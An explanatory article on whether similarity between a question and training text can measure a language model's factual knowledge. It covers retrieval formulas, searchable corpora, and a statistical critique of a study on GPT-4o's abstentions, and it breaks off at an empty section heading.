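# Similarity between questions and training text as a measure of what a language model knows

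## What does it mean for a language model to know something?

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, writes by repeatedly predicting which word is likely to come next. It picks up facts from the enormous body of text on which its developers train it, but nobody has a list of those facts. The usual way to find out what a model knows is to ask it questions and mark the answers. Some researchers have tried to do this without the model's answers, by searching a body of text for passages close in meaning to a question. They treat a very similar passage as a sign that the model can access the knowledge. The search produces a retrieval score, which measures how close the question is to the passages found. Whether the score also measures anything about the model depends partly on what "know" means, and researchers use the word in several ways.

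### How facts get into a model

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in the textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate the process with the unfinished sentence "The author of *A Room of One's Own* is ..." A program will predict the next words better if it has stored in some form the fact that Virginia Woolf wrote the book. During training, the program makes such predictions across the whole body of text. After each batch, an automatic procedure slightly adjusts the program's parameters, the numbers from which it computes its predictions, so that the words that actually came next become more probable. Llama 3.1 405B, a model from Meta, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). This long first stage of training is called pretraining, and its text is called the training corpus. Developers then tune the model further for chat and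 for following instructions.

Unless someone connects it to a search tool, a trained model answers a question about Woolf using only its parameters, because it no longer has access to the training corpus.

Treating a language model's parameters as a store of facts was still a fairly new idea in 2019. In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) proposed that a model knows that Dante was born in Florence if it correctly fills the blank in "Dante was born in ___". They wrote one template by hand for each type of fact, and noticed that a different template could give better or worse results for the same fact. So they concluded that their test gave a lower bound on what a model knows.

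A year later, *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters of a Language Model?* (Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer, 2020) used ordinary questions instead of fill-in-the-blank sentences. Most earlier question-answering systems could consult documents, as in an open-book exam. Roberts and colleagues removed the documents and called the task closed-book question answering. A model's closed-book accuracy is the share of questions it answers correctly without documents, and it remains the standard measure of factual knowledge.

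### Four senses of "know"

The question "What band had its first gig at a club called the Boardwalk?" is adapted from an example in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026). The answer is Oasis. Someone who claims that a model knows this could mean any of four things.

In the weakest sense, a model knows a fact if its training corpus contains a text stating it. This is exposure, and it describes only the text, not what the model learned from it. Models with the same exposure can differ in how many questions they answer correctly. Roberts and colleagues tested several sizes of the model T5, all pretrained on the same collection of text. On a set of quiz-league questions, the smallest version, with 220 million parameters, answered 29.1% correctly, and the version with 11 billion answered 50.1%. As the researchers pointed out, nothing in the training procedure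 guarantees that a model will learn a given fact.

A stronger claim is that the parameters hold the fact. Researchers cannot look it up there directly, so Calderon and colleagues test for storage by recreating the conditions of training. They cut off a Wikipedia passage just before the words that complete the fact and have the model continue. In a variant, they replace the last sentence with a direct question. If more than half of the model's gradable answers are right on either task, they count the fact as encoded. For Oasis, the model would get a passage about the band that stops just before the name of the club. The test is generous because the passages average 116 words and give the model a lot of context. Other researchers examine the model's internal states instead, and *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) lists several studies that read the correct answer from those states when the model's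 output was wrong.

Another sense of knowing is recall, the ability to produce the fact when asked. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) count a piece of knowledge as accessible if at least one rewording of a question, with no added hints, gets the right answer. They also vary the instructions and the settings that control how the model picks its words. A model might miss the quiz question as worded above but answer correctly when asked to name the band whose first concert took place at the Boardwalk. The result depends on which wordings the tester tries. Trying more can show that a seemingly missing fact is accessible, but cannot make an accessible fact count as missing. Kim and colleagues add that nobody can verify from outside whether a model has a fact it never produces, because a stored but unreachable fact looks the same as an absent one.

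The most demanding sense of "know" is reliability. Calderon and colleagues use the word only for facts that a model gets right however the question is asked. They ask about each fact in both directions ("Where did Oasis play their first gig?" and "Who played their first gig at the Boardwalk?"), with two wordings for each, and the model must pass the same majority threshold on all four questions. A single success is enough to show that a fact is stored, but a model that fails any of the four questions does not count as knowing it. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts in the test but could not recall 25–33% without first working through intermediate reasoning.

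Philosophers have argued about such standards for much longer. Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, compared five philosophical definitions of knowledge with the practice of language-model research and found the practice loose. One definition requires a true belief that fits with one's other beliefs, and another requires a true belief that is justified. Both are meant to exclude lucky guesses, which can pass a single fill-in-the-blank test. Fierro and colleagues describe a model that completes "The capital of Germany is" with Berlin, but names Hamburg when the sentence begins "The city which is the capital of Germany is called". By the 2019 rule, that model knows the capital of Germany, though few people would want to rely on it.

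### Why measure without asking the model

Closed-book testing works when somebody already has the right answers. But people mostly use language models for questions they can't already answer, and a fluent but made-up answer can look the same as a correct one.

One remedy is to ask the model how sure it is, or to read its confidence from the probabilities it assigns to its own words. Jurafsky and Martin are skeptical of this because, they say, language models "often give a very wrong answer with complete certainty". Kim and colleagues include this misplaced confidence in their definition of a hallucination. They argue that a confident error is more dangerous than a hesitant one because it gives the reader no cue to check.

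A score based on the similarity between a question and training text can be computed before the model generates an answer, so a system could use it to decide whether to answer, fetch documents or decline. The score does not depend on what the model outputs about its own knowledge, and it requires no access to the model's parameters, which many companies keep private. It does require text to search, and because these companies also seldom release their training corpora, researchers often use a substitute such as Wikipedia.

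### How a computer judges that two texts are close

The older method works on shared words. BM25, a standard search formula, gives a document credit for each word that it has in common with the query:

score = sum over query words of log(N / df) × tf / (k × (1 − b + b × L / Lavg) + tf)

N is the number of documents in the collection and df is the number that contain the word, so the logarithm makes rare words count for more. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate this with Shakespeare's 37 plays. "Romeo" appears in only one of them and gets a weight of 1.57 (in base 10), while "good" appears in all 37 and gets zero. In the rest of the formula, tf is how often the word occurs in the document, L is the document's length and Lavg is the average length. k is usually set between 1.2 and 2, and b at 0.75. In a document of average length, with k at 1.2, a word that occurs once gets 45% of its full weight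 and a word that occurs ten times gets 89%, so further repetitions soon add little.

BM25 counts only exact word matches, which is a well-known flaw. If a question mentions a "first gig", those two words add nothing to its similarity score with a passage about a "debut concert".

Embeddings get around this. An embedding is a list of numbers, typically hundreds of them, that a neural network computes for a text; the network's developers train it so that texts with similar meanings receive similar lists. To compare two texts, a program treats each list as an arrow in space and takes the cosine of the angle between the arrows:

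cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Suppose that embeddings had only two numbers, and that a question's embedding was (3, 4) and a passage's was (4, 3). Multiplying the matching entries and adding the products gives 12 + 12 = 24. Drawn as arrows, both embeddings have length 5, the square root of 9 + 16. Dividing 24 by the product of the lengths, 25, gives a cosine similarity of 0.96. A passage at (4, −3) would get 12 − 12 = 0, because its arrow is at right angles to the question's. The scale runs from −1 to 1. The length of an arrow doesn't affect the result, so a passage at (8, 6) would also get 0.96.

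A retrieval score is usually the highest cosine similarity between the question and the passages that a search returns. It does not measure whether any of those passages contains the answer.

### From a similar passage to a trustworthy answer

Suppose that a search for the Boardwalk question returns a passage with a cosine similarity of 0.9. Getting from that number to the conclusion that the model's answer deserves trust takes a chain of inferences:

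1. The text searched resembles the training text. If the search covered Wikipedia, the model must have trained on Wikipedia or on something that covers the same ground.
2. The similar passage contains the answer. A passage about some other band's first night at the Boardwalk could score very high and never mention Oasis.
3. The model stored the fact and can recall it. Exposure makes this more likely and does not ensure it.
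4. The model's answer can therefore be trusted. But the passage may itself be mistaken, or the model may recall the fact under one wording and miss it under the one that a user happens to choose.

If each inference in the chain held nine times in ten, independently of the others, the whole chain would hold only about two times in three. Evidence for one inference also does little to support the others. *NanoKnow* (2026) reports that models of every size tested were more accurate on questions whose answers appear in their training text, which is good support for the step from exposure to recall. It doesn't show that text found in a different corpus was also in the training text, or that a passage similar to the question contains the answer.

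A low similarity score is weak evidence that a model doesn't know a fact, because the model can sometimes work it out from other facts it has stored. Calderon and colleagues found a few answers that seem to have been worked out this way.

### Judging the score itself

Whether a score separates correct answers from wrong ones has to be tested, usually with the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. For example, if two correct answers score 0.9 and 0.6 and two wrong ones score 0.7 and 0.3, the correct answer has the higher score in three of the four correct-wrong pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random scores give 0.5 on average, and perfect separation gives 1. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.742 for one conventionally trained model answering questions about supplied passages.

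AUROC depends only on how confidence values rank the answers, while calibration depends on the values themselves. When a well-calibrated model gives answers with 80% confidence, about 80% of them are right. Halving every confidence value would leave the AUROC unchanged but ruin the calibration. The difference matters for retrieval scores because a cosine similarity of 0.8 is not a probability. Such scores might rank questions usefully, but they must be converted using real results before they can give the chance of a correct answer.

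Even a good AUROC would not show what the score measures. Psychologists faced the same problem with personality tests, and *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) is the classic treatment of it. A construct is an attribute that nobody can observe directly, such as proneness to anxiety, and a test has construct validity if its score measures the construct it is named after. In the paper's example, scores on a test correlate with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. The test might measure anxiety or academic ambition. Anxiety is the better interpretation if the scores also correlate with other people's ratings of how tense the students are, and barely correlate with the students' career aims.

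A retrieval score that rises with accuracy is open to the same doubt. It might reflect what the model has stored, or only that the question concerns a famous subject, which has plenty of text written about it and would be easy for any model. Language-model research has not been strict about such doubts. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 articles presenting benchmarks (standard tests for models) and found that 53.4% offered evidence of construct validity.

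Two narrower forms of validity apply directly to retrieval scores. Convergent validity is agreement between measures of the same thing, so a retrieval score should rise and fall with closed-book accuracy if both reflect what a model knows. *The Incremental Validity of Psychological Testing and Assessment* (Hunsley and Meyer, 2003) defines incremental validity as whether a measure improves a prediction beyond what other data allow. The obvious baseline for retrieval scores is the model's own confidence, which is imperfect but takes almost no extra computation once the model has produced an answer.

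## How is a retrieval score computed, and from which text?

To compute a retrieval score, a researcher chooses a body of text, cuts it into passages, and computes an embedding for each passage and for the question. A search program then finds the passages closest to the question, and a formula combines their cosine similarities into one number. Researchers make different choices at every step, the hardest being which text to search, so the same question can get very different scores for the same language model.

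### Turning similarities into one number

Call the question's embedding q and the passages' embeddings p1, p2, p3 and so on, from the most similar to the least. The usual score is the maximum, which depends only on the closest passage:

maximum = cos(q, p1)

Another option is to average the k closest passages, with k fixed in advance:

mean of top k = [cos(q, p1) + cos(q, p2) + ... + cos(q, pk)] / k

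Or the researcher can set a threshold t and count the passages that reach it:

count = number of passages p with cos(q, p) ≥ t

One close passage is enough to make the maximum high, even in a corpus of billions, whereas the mean is high only if several passages are close. The count can distinguish a topic with ten relevant pages from one with ten thousand, but it depends heavily on the threshold t. Density estimates avoid a sharp cut-off by giving each passage a weight that shrinks with its distance from the question.

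This example and its numbers are invented. Suppose someone asks, "Who won the Tarnbrook Medal for bridge design in 2011?" The closest passage in the corpus, with a cosine similarity of 0.84, is an encyclopedia entry about the medal's founder, rules and yearly ceremony. A newspaper report that names the 2011 winner scores only 0.61, because most of it is about the dinner and the speeches. A profile of the 2014 winner scores 0.56. Another question, "Which river does the Tarnbrook Bridge cross?", has three close passages, which score 0.76, 0.74 and 0.72 and all name the river.

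| Score (invented numbers) | Medal question | River question |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Mean of top 3 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| Count at t = 0.7 | 1 | 3 |
| Count at t = 0.8 | 1 | 0 |

The medal question ranks higher by maximum, but the river question ranks higher by mean. Raising the threshold from 0.7 to 0.8 reverses the order of the counts. The medal question also gets its high maximum from an entry that names no winner. Removing the newspaper report from the corpus would remove the answer but leave the maximum at 0.84.

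### Choices that change the score

A passage gets one embedding, however long it is. If a 3,000-word history of engineering prizes mentions the Tarnbrook Medal in only one sentence, that sentence barely affects the embedding, and the similarity to the medal question will probably be low. The sentence would score much higher if it were embedded on its own. But cutting text too finely separates facts from their subjects. For example, "She won it in 2011" doesn't identify the winner or the prize without the sentence before it.

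Embedding models also have length limits. *Parametric Knowledge is Not All You Need* (Kusuma, Qorib and Ng, 2026) searched the training text of Pythia, a family of open models. Its program split long documents by paragraph and, where the pieces were still too long, by line, then by word and finally by character. Other programs drop the excess text. *Labeling Free-text Data using Language Model Ensembles* (2025) used an embedding model that ignores everything after the first 384 words. Comparing a long text with a short one can also introduce errors, so *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2023) cut models' answers into short chunks before comparing them with stock expressions of uncertainty.

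Cosine similarities from different embedding models are not on the same scale. *Labeling Free-text Data using Language Model Ensembles* reports that some models give an average similarity of around 0.5 and others an average near 0. A score of 0.5 could therefore be ordinary for one model and a strong match for another, and a threshold chosen for one model is of little use with another. To correct for this, the researchers measured each topic's similarity to an empty string and used that as the zero point.

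The score can also depend on how many passages the search returns. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the training data of the open model Olmo 3 for items that pose essentially the same task as a test problem. The closest item was a true equivalent for only 28.4% of programming-contest problems, but 75.9% had an equivalent among the 100 closest items. A score based only on the highest similarity would have used a non-equivalent item for most of these problems. The pattern may differ for factual questions, since a passage can answer one without otherwise resembling it much.

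The researcher must also decide what to search with. To find which quiz questions Pythia's training text could answer, Kusuma and colleagues first looked for documents containing both the question's keywords and the correct answer. A language model read up to 100 of them to judge whether they were sufficient. If none was, they ran an embedding search with the question alone and checked the ten closest documents. *NanoKnow* instead starts with a BM25 search using the question, then checks the top 100 documents for the answer's exact words, and then has a language model judge the results.

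Searching with the answer finds passages that the question alone would miss, such as the newspaper report in the invented example. But somebody must already have the answer, so this method suits building test sets and can't score a user's new question. *InfiniSearch* (Ruckdeschel, Bogers and Rogers, 2026) describes a method that avoids this requirement, in which a language model writes a hypothetical answer and the program searches for text similar to it. The score then depends partly on a model's output, which researchers hoped to avoid. If the hypothetical answer names the wrong engineer, the search may return passages about that engineer.

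An embedding search always returns a passage, because every question has a nearest one, however distant. A keyword search can find nothing, and researchers then have to decide what score to record. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) recorded 0 for the 320 of 1,000 questions on which their Wikipedia search failed. Scores for successful searches went as low as −0.165, so a failed search could score higher than a successful one. Marking the failures as missing would have distinguished them from searches that found unrelated text.

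### Searchable training corpora

The ideal text to search is the model's own training corpus, but this is seldom available. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, audited the documentation of 41 model releases available by August 2026. For 27 releases, the developer had published the parameters but little of what went into them, and none of the 27 included enough information to reconstruct the training data. The other 14 all did, which is partly true by definition because Islam and Zaman sorted the releases by how much their developers had shared.

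These are the main families whose training text outsiders can search:

| Models | Training text | Size | Public search index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | the Pile | 383 billion tokens | infini-gram |
| RedPajama-INCITE | RedPajama | 1.4 trillion tokens | infini-gram |
| OLMo | Dolma 1.7 | 2.6 trillion tokens | infini-gram |
| OLMo 2 | OLMo-mix | 4.6 trillion tokens | infini-gram |
| Olmo 3 | Dolma 3 | 9.3 trillion tokens | none on infini-gram's list in June 2026 |
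| nanochat, until March 2026 | FineWeb-Edu | 97 million documents | BM25 index from *NanoKnow* |

The first five token counts come from infini-gram's *API Endpoint* page and, for Dolma 3, from InfoQ (2025). The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit, developed the three OLMo generations. Dolma 3 is larger than what any one model trained on. The European Open Source AI Index's *OLMo* page links to the data that Ai2 released for Olmo 3.1, and the main dataset has 5.5 trillion tokens, according to its name. In *Introducing Olmicro*, Wiggers (2026) announced five more open models from Ai2 on November 30, all of them small and meant for the kind of research that has relied on Pythia since 2023.

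Ruckdeschel and colleagues call infini-gram the only public index of a training corpus on the scale of OLMo 2's. It is a sorted list of every position in the text, so a program can find any phrase in a fraction of a second, but only where the wording matches exactly. OlmoTrace, a tool from Ai2 (2025), uses infini-gram to show users which training documents contain the same words as a model's answer. When Ruckdeschel and colleagues asked OLMo 2 about vicarious trauma, the distress of people who work with trauma victims, the model answered that the condition can "lead to similar symptoms such as anxiety". One of the documents OlmoTrace found for this phrase was about nicotine and caffeine.

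InfiniSearch adds a search by meaning on top of infini-gram. A language model suggests related terms, such as "compassion fatigue" for vicarious trauma, and infini-gram fetches documents that contain them. A small embedding model keeps the 1,000 most similar documents, and a slower program reorders the best 100. The initial word search is the weak point. On a standard test collection, the key terms in the question could reach 69.6% of the relevant documents, and the suggested terms raised this to 85.0%. For the hardest tenth of the questions, it was still only 45.4%. So a question can get a low score from such a system because the word search never passed the right document to the embedding model.

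Even a public corpus may not match the text a model was trained on. Nanochat is a family of small chat models that the programmer Andrej Karpathy designed for teaching and experiments. Its leaderboard records a switch from FineWeb-Edu to another dataset, ClimbMix, on March 4, 2026, so the FineWeb-Edu index suits only models from the older recipe. Some of those models trained on only a small part of the indexed text. The index covers 171 gigabytes, but the programmer Simon Willison noted that the default version trained on about 24 gigabytes of FineWeb-Edu, so it never processed about 86% of the indexed text. Larger nanochat models train on more of it.

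Licensing also leaves gaps in the text available to search. The Soofi S team published the size of every training source for its open German and English model, and the number of passes over each. But *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) explains that the team can't redistribute the text of one source, the Genios corpus, because it is under a commercial license. A fact that appeared only in Genios would seem absent from the training data to anyone who searched the public part.

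### What an index costs

Few researchers compute embedding scores over a whole training corpus, mainly because it takes so much computation. Kusuma and colleagues built a word index of Pythia's training text in about 2 hours, running 68 parallel processes on one ordinary processor. The embedding index took 240 hours on three Nvidia A100s, which are expensive AI chips. Searching it was also about ten times slower, so they checked only ten documents per question instead of 100.

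Pythia's deduplicated corpus has 207 billion tokens, which is small by current standards. At the same speed, OLMo 2's 4.6 trillion tokens would take about 5,300 hours, or more than seven months. Splitting that larger corpus into 500-token passages would produce about 9.2 billion embeddings. At 1,024 numbers per embedding and two bytes per number, they would take up nearly 19 terabytes.

Researchers can save space by storing less precise versions of the embeddings, which makes the similarities approximate too. *Knowledge Rumination for Pre-trained Language Models* (2023) did this with an index of 2.6 million Wikipedia sentences. Researchers can also embed only a sample of the text. Spiesberger and colleagues embedded 1% of Olmo 3's pretraining text and all of its later tuning data, 260 gigabytes in total, which took two days on eight of Nvidia's newer H100 chips. A 1% sample works well for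 estimating how common something is but badly for finding a rare fact. If five documents in the corpus name the medal's winner, the sample has about a 5% chance of including at least one of them. With 100 such documents, the chance would be 63%.

Exact-phrase indexes take much less computation to build for the amount of text they cover. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) reports indexing 46 terabytes of web text in 50 days on a single machine with 128 processor cores, or in 19 hours on 75 such machines. These indexes can count how often a name appears but cannot measure how close a passage is in meaning to a question.

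### Stand-ins for closed corpora

Wikipedia, which is free, compact and full of facts, is a common stand-in for the training text of closed models such as GPT-5. Web archives are another. Infini-gram mini's *API Endpoint* page lists an index of 3 billion documents from the January 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of text that models reproduce word for word, used the public corpus SlimPajama in place of Llama 2's unavailable training text and cautioned that the matches were not confirmed training examples. Likewise, a score from any stand-in corpus does not confirm that the model was trained on the matching text.

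A stand-in can lack text that the model trained on. For example, Wikipedia's article on the Tarnbrook Medal may not list the winners, but the developer may have licensed the newspaper that reported them. The score would then be too low. It can also be too high, because stand-ins contain text that the developer left out. Developers filter web pages for quality, and Islam and Zaman point out that naming Common Crawl as a source does not reveal which pages a company kept. They also cite an audit of C4, a filtered web corpus, which found that the filters disproportionately removed text associated with minorities. For questions about these groups, a search of the raw web could find pages that the model never trained on.

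Dates cause a similar error. A model can't have learned who won a medal awarded after the developer stopped collecting text, but the live version of Wikipedia may cover the ceremony in detail. Saved copies of Wikipedia solve this only if the developer has disclosed when it stopped collecting text.

Duplicates affect each formula differently. If the corpus in the invented example contained three copies of the encyclopedia entry, the medal question's maximum would stay at 0.84, but the mean of the top 3 would rise from 0.67 to 0.84 and the count at 0.7 would rise from 1 to 3. Removing the extra copies discards useful information, because repetition affects what a model learns. Islam and Zaman cite experiments in which models reproduced less of their training text after researchers had removed duplicates from it. Developers also repeat some sources deliberately, as the Soofi S team did, and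 a stand-in corpus does not show which ones.

Pretraining text is also only part of what a model learns from. After FineWeb-Edu, the default nanochat recipe that Willison described uses 568,000 more examples, including 460,000 from SmolTalk, a collection of mostly machine-written conversations, and 100,000 multiple-choice questions. A search of FineWeb-Edu covers none of these examples. Later training data can also contain questions that researchers use as tests. Spiesberger and colleagues found at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, word for word in data from the last stage of Olmo 3's training. Ai2 has since corrected this. Outsiders could find the overlap only because Ai2 had published that data along with the pretraining text.

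An experiment by Kusuma and colleagues suggests that one text may help a model more than another even when both contain the same answer. They tuned a version of Pythia to use documents, then gave it one document for each answerable question. The model scored 68.3 out of 100 with documents from Pythia's training text and 60.6 with documents supplied by the makers of the quiz set. The score combines accuracy when answering with the share of answerable questions the model got right. The researchers concluded that text from pretraining helps more than outside text. But a language model had already checked that the training documents contained the answers, while the quiz set's makers had matched documents to questions automatically, so some of the gap may come from better documents.

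Researchers can use open models to measure how much a substitute corpus distorts the score. Pythia, for example, was trained on the Pile, so they could score the same questions against the Pile and against Wikipedia and check whether both rank the questions in the same order. Close agreement would support using Wikipedia scores for closed models, but it would not prove those scores reliable, because the Pile includes Wikipedia and a newer model's corpus may resemble Wikipedia much less.

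## Does the score explain when a model declines to answer?

In a 2026 study in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Kumaran and colleagues hypothesized that a language model abstains, or declines to answer a question, when its confidence is low. They used the Wikipedia-based retrieval score described in the last section to test a rival explanation, that a model abstains when the relevant knowledge is hard to access. The score predicted abstention far worse than confidence did, so they ruled out the rival explanation. That conclusion holds only if the score measured access to knowledge, and their own figures suggest that it barely did.

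### The experiment

The questions came from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions from OpenAI. According to Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, each has a single indisputable answer, and OpenAI collected them to be hard for its model GPT-4. In the original test, models write their own answers, but Kumaran and colleagues turned 1,000 of the questions into multiple choice, using a small Google model to write three wrong options for each. One question asks who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, and the options are Linus Pauling, Michael Sugeno (the correct answer), Kazuo Tanaka and Golden Gate.

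Most of the analysis concerns OpenAI's GPT-4o. In the first round it had to choose one of the four options, and got 63.7% right. Its confidence was the probability it gave to its chosen option, calibrated on 1,000 other questions.

In the second round GPT-4o could also choose a fifth option, to abstain. Every question had a correct option, but the instructions warned that some might not and added, "It's better to be safe than sorry." GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions, answered 30.0% correctly and got 13.4% wrong.

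The researchers then tried to predict the second-round abstentions from first-round confidence, the retrieval score, the question's difficulty, and ten numbers summarizing the question's embedding, which were meant to capture its topic and type. They measured difficulty as GPT-4o's accuracy over 20 runs with the options shuffled, so a high value means an easy question.

To compute the score, a program sent each question to Wikipedia's search and took the top five results. It kept the first 500 characters of the summary, roughly 80 words, from up to three of those articles. A small model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, computed the embeddings, and the score was the highest cosine similarity. With the 320 failed searches counted as 0, the scores had a mean of 0.280 and a standard deviation of 0.247.

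### How well the score predicted abstention

The researchers used logistic regression to estimate, from one or more predictors, the probability that GPT-4o abstains. The fit's pseudo-R² is 0 if the predictors do no better than the overall abstention rate, and 1 if they predict every decision perfectly.

| Predictor used alone | Pseudo-R² |
|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.106 |
| Difficulty | 0.019 |
| Embedding summary (ten numbers) | 0.017 |
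| Retrieval score | 0.005 |

The retrieval score ranked last, although its effect was probably not zero. The published fit statistics imply a P value of about 0.007, so a predictor with no effect would do this well less than 1% of the time.

With all the predictors in one regression, the retrieval score's effect was no longer statistically significant (P = 0.178). Kumaran and colleagues compared predictors using standardized effects, which are the changes in the log-odds of abstaining when a predictor rises by one standard deviation. The effect was −0.989 for confidence and −0.102 for the retrieval score, so a rise of that size cut the odds of abstaining by 63% for confidence and 10% for the retrieval score. The 95% confidence interval for the retrieval score runs from a 22% cut in the odds to a 5% increase.

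Including confidence in the same regression makes the result harder to interpret. If access to knowledge affects abstention, it probably does so by making the model more confident. Holding confidence constant would then remove the effect the researchers were looking for. In the GPT-4o results, the likelihood-ratio statistic, which measures how much a predictor improves the fit, was about 7.2 for the retrieval score alone and 2.96 once the regression included confidence. Both numbers are too small to support a firm conclusion, but the drop is what one would expect if confidence accounted for part of a small effect.

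Even a much better measure of knowledge might have failed to explain abstention in this experiment. Difficulty, which is GPT-4o's own success rate on each question, should be closer to what the model knows than any Wikipedia search, but its pseudo-R² was only 0.019. GPT-4o chose the right option for about 637 questions in the first round and 300 in the second. Even if all 134 of its wrong answers in the second round were on questions it had got right in the first, it must have declined about 200 other questions it had got right. Some of those first-round answers were surely guesses, but the cautious instructions still led GPT-4o to abstain on many questions it could answer. This weakens the link between abstention and any measure of knowledge.

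### Eleven decisions about the same question

In a later round, the researchers told GPT-4o to answer only if its confidence was above a given threshold, and otherwise to pass the question to an imaginary all-knowing model. They asked all 1,000 questions at 11 thresholds, from 0% to 100% in steps of 10, which gave 11,000 decisions.

The retrieval score did better here. Its standardized effect was −0.22, about a fifth of the −1.09 for confidence but larger in magnitude than the effect of difficulty (0.05) or of any of the ten embedding numbers (0.11 at most). The reported standard error, which measures the estimate's likely chance error, was 0.03, and the P value was below 10⁻¹⁶.

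That standard error is too small. The regression treated the 11,000 decisions as independent, but they involve only 1,000 questions, and a question's retrieval score is the same all 11 times. If a question's odd wording makes GPT-4o more likely to abstain, the model will probably abstain at several thresholds, and the regression will count each abstention as independent evidence about the retrieval score.

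A rough limit on the error comes from assuming that GPT-4o's 11 decisions about each question always matched. The data would then amount to only 1,000 independent decisions, and the true standard error would be √11, or about 3.3, times larger. That would make it about 0.085 and the P value about 0.01. The effect therefore probably still holds, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the published P value implies.

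Kumaran and colleagues acknowledge that repeated questions may make their standard errors slightly too small. They argue that the effects of confidence and the threshold are too large for this to matter, which is true of those two predictors but doesn't cover the retrieval score. Elsewhere in the study, they used standard errors that allow for repeated questions.

### The other models

The researchers also tested Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, and two Chinese models, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B. They dropped a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, because it abstained on only 4% of the questions. For Gemma, DeepSeek and Qwen, the main regression tables include confidence and difficulty but leave out the retrieval score. It appears only in supplementary tables, where the researchers combined it with difficulty and the embedding numbers. This table brings together the pseudo-R² values for the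 round in which models could abstain freely:

| Model | Share abstained | Difficulty alone | Difficulty, embeddings and retrieval score | The same plus confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56.6% | 0.019 | 0.044 | 0.153 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 27.2% | 0.026 | 0.084 | 0.143 |
| DeepSeek 671B | 82.0% | 0.017 | 0.034 | 0.191 |
| Qwen 80B | 43.8% | 0.011 | 0.055 | 0.121 |

Confidence improved the predictions for every model, as the researchers say, but its lead over the alternatives varied. For Gemma, adding the embedding numbers and the retrieval score to difficulty raised the pseudo-R² by 0.058, and then adding confidence raised it by another 0.059. Eleven extra predictors would raise the figure by about 0.01 by chance, so most of the first gain is probably real. The embedding numbers may account for nearly all of that gain, since they did better than the retrieval score for GPT-4o. The tables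 do not separate their effects, so the only direct evidence against the retrieval score is from GPT-4o.

### What the score was measuring

The study's main text describes the score as the similarity between a question and passages "from the model's training corpus", but the supplement says the passages came from Wikipedia, which is at best a stand-in for that corpus. The supplement also calls the score a measure of access to external knowledge, which is different from similarity to training text. GPT-4o had no search tool in the experiment and never received the passages, so how easy a Wikipedia article is to find could affect its behavior only indirectly, for example if subjects that are easy to find were also common in its training text.

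Kumaran and colleagues call their measure a RAG score, after retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program finds relevant documents and a language model uses them to write an answer. They cite Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) for the score. That paper, *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, introduced the method's name but doesn't define any measure of what a model knows. It uses the phrase "RAG scores" once, for its system's accuracy at checking factual claims.

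The nearest thing in it is a weight that determines how much each retrieved passage contributes to the answer:

weight of passage z for question x = exp(d(z) · q(x)) / sum of the same quantity over all retrieved passages

Here d(z) and q(x) are the embeddings of the passage and the question. The weights add up to 1, so they show only how the passages compare with one another. Five passages would each get a weight of 0.2 whether they were all equally useless or all equally good. Lewis and colleagues also tried adding an empty "null document" whose weight could have indicated that the search had found nothing useful. This would have been closer to a measure of available knowledge, but it didn't improve the system's performance and they left it out.

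Their search was also more thorough. They divided all of Wikipedia into 21 million 100-word passages and used a search model trained to find passages that contain answers. Kumaran and colleagues looked only at the openings of up to three articles. For the Rosenblatt Award question, such an opening would probably describe the award without listing its winners.

### What the failed searches did to the score

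According to the supplement, a score of 0 after a failed search indicates "no accessible knowledge". That can't be right for many of the 320 questions where the search failed. *HalluLens* (2025), a paper on testing models for made-up answers, reports that Wikipedia is one of the sources for about 3,500 of SimpleQA's 4,300 questions, or 81%. If the 1,000 questions are typical of the whole set, only about 190 of them lack a Wikipedia source. Even if the search failed on all of those, about 130 of the failures would be on questions that have one. If the search failed equally often on both kinds of question, the number would be about 260.

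A failed search is also poor evidence about whether the model can answer a question. Lewis and colleagues' system correctly answered 11.8% of the questions for which no retrieved passage contained the answer, using clues in the passages or knowledge stored in its parameters.

These failures dominate the score. The published figures are enough to work out by how much. The 320 failures contribute nothing to the overall mean of 0.280, so the mean among the 680 successful searches must be

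0.280 / 0.68 = 0.41

The variance is the square of the standard deviation, and for the whole set it is 0.247² = 0.061. Part of it comes from differences between one successful search and another. The rest comes from the gap between successes, with their mean of 0.41, and failures, which all sit at 0. That part is

0.68 × 0.32 × 0.41² = 0.037

Dividing 0.037 by 0.061 gives about 0.6, so roughly 60% of the variation in the score reflects only whether the search returned anything. The other 40% reflects how similar the retrieved text was to the question.

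A failed search might indicate something about what the model knows, for instance if Wikipedia's search has more trouble with obscure subjects. It might equally depend on the question's length or phrasing. The researchers could have separated these possibilities by treating search failure as a separate predictor and using the similarity only where the search succeeded.

### A correlation of 0.034

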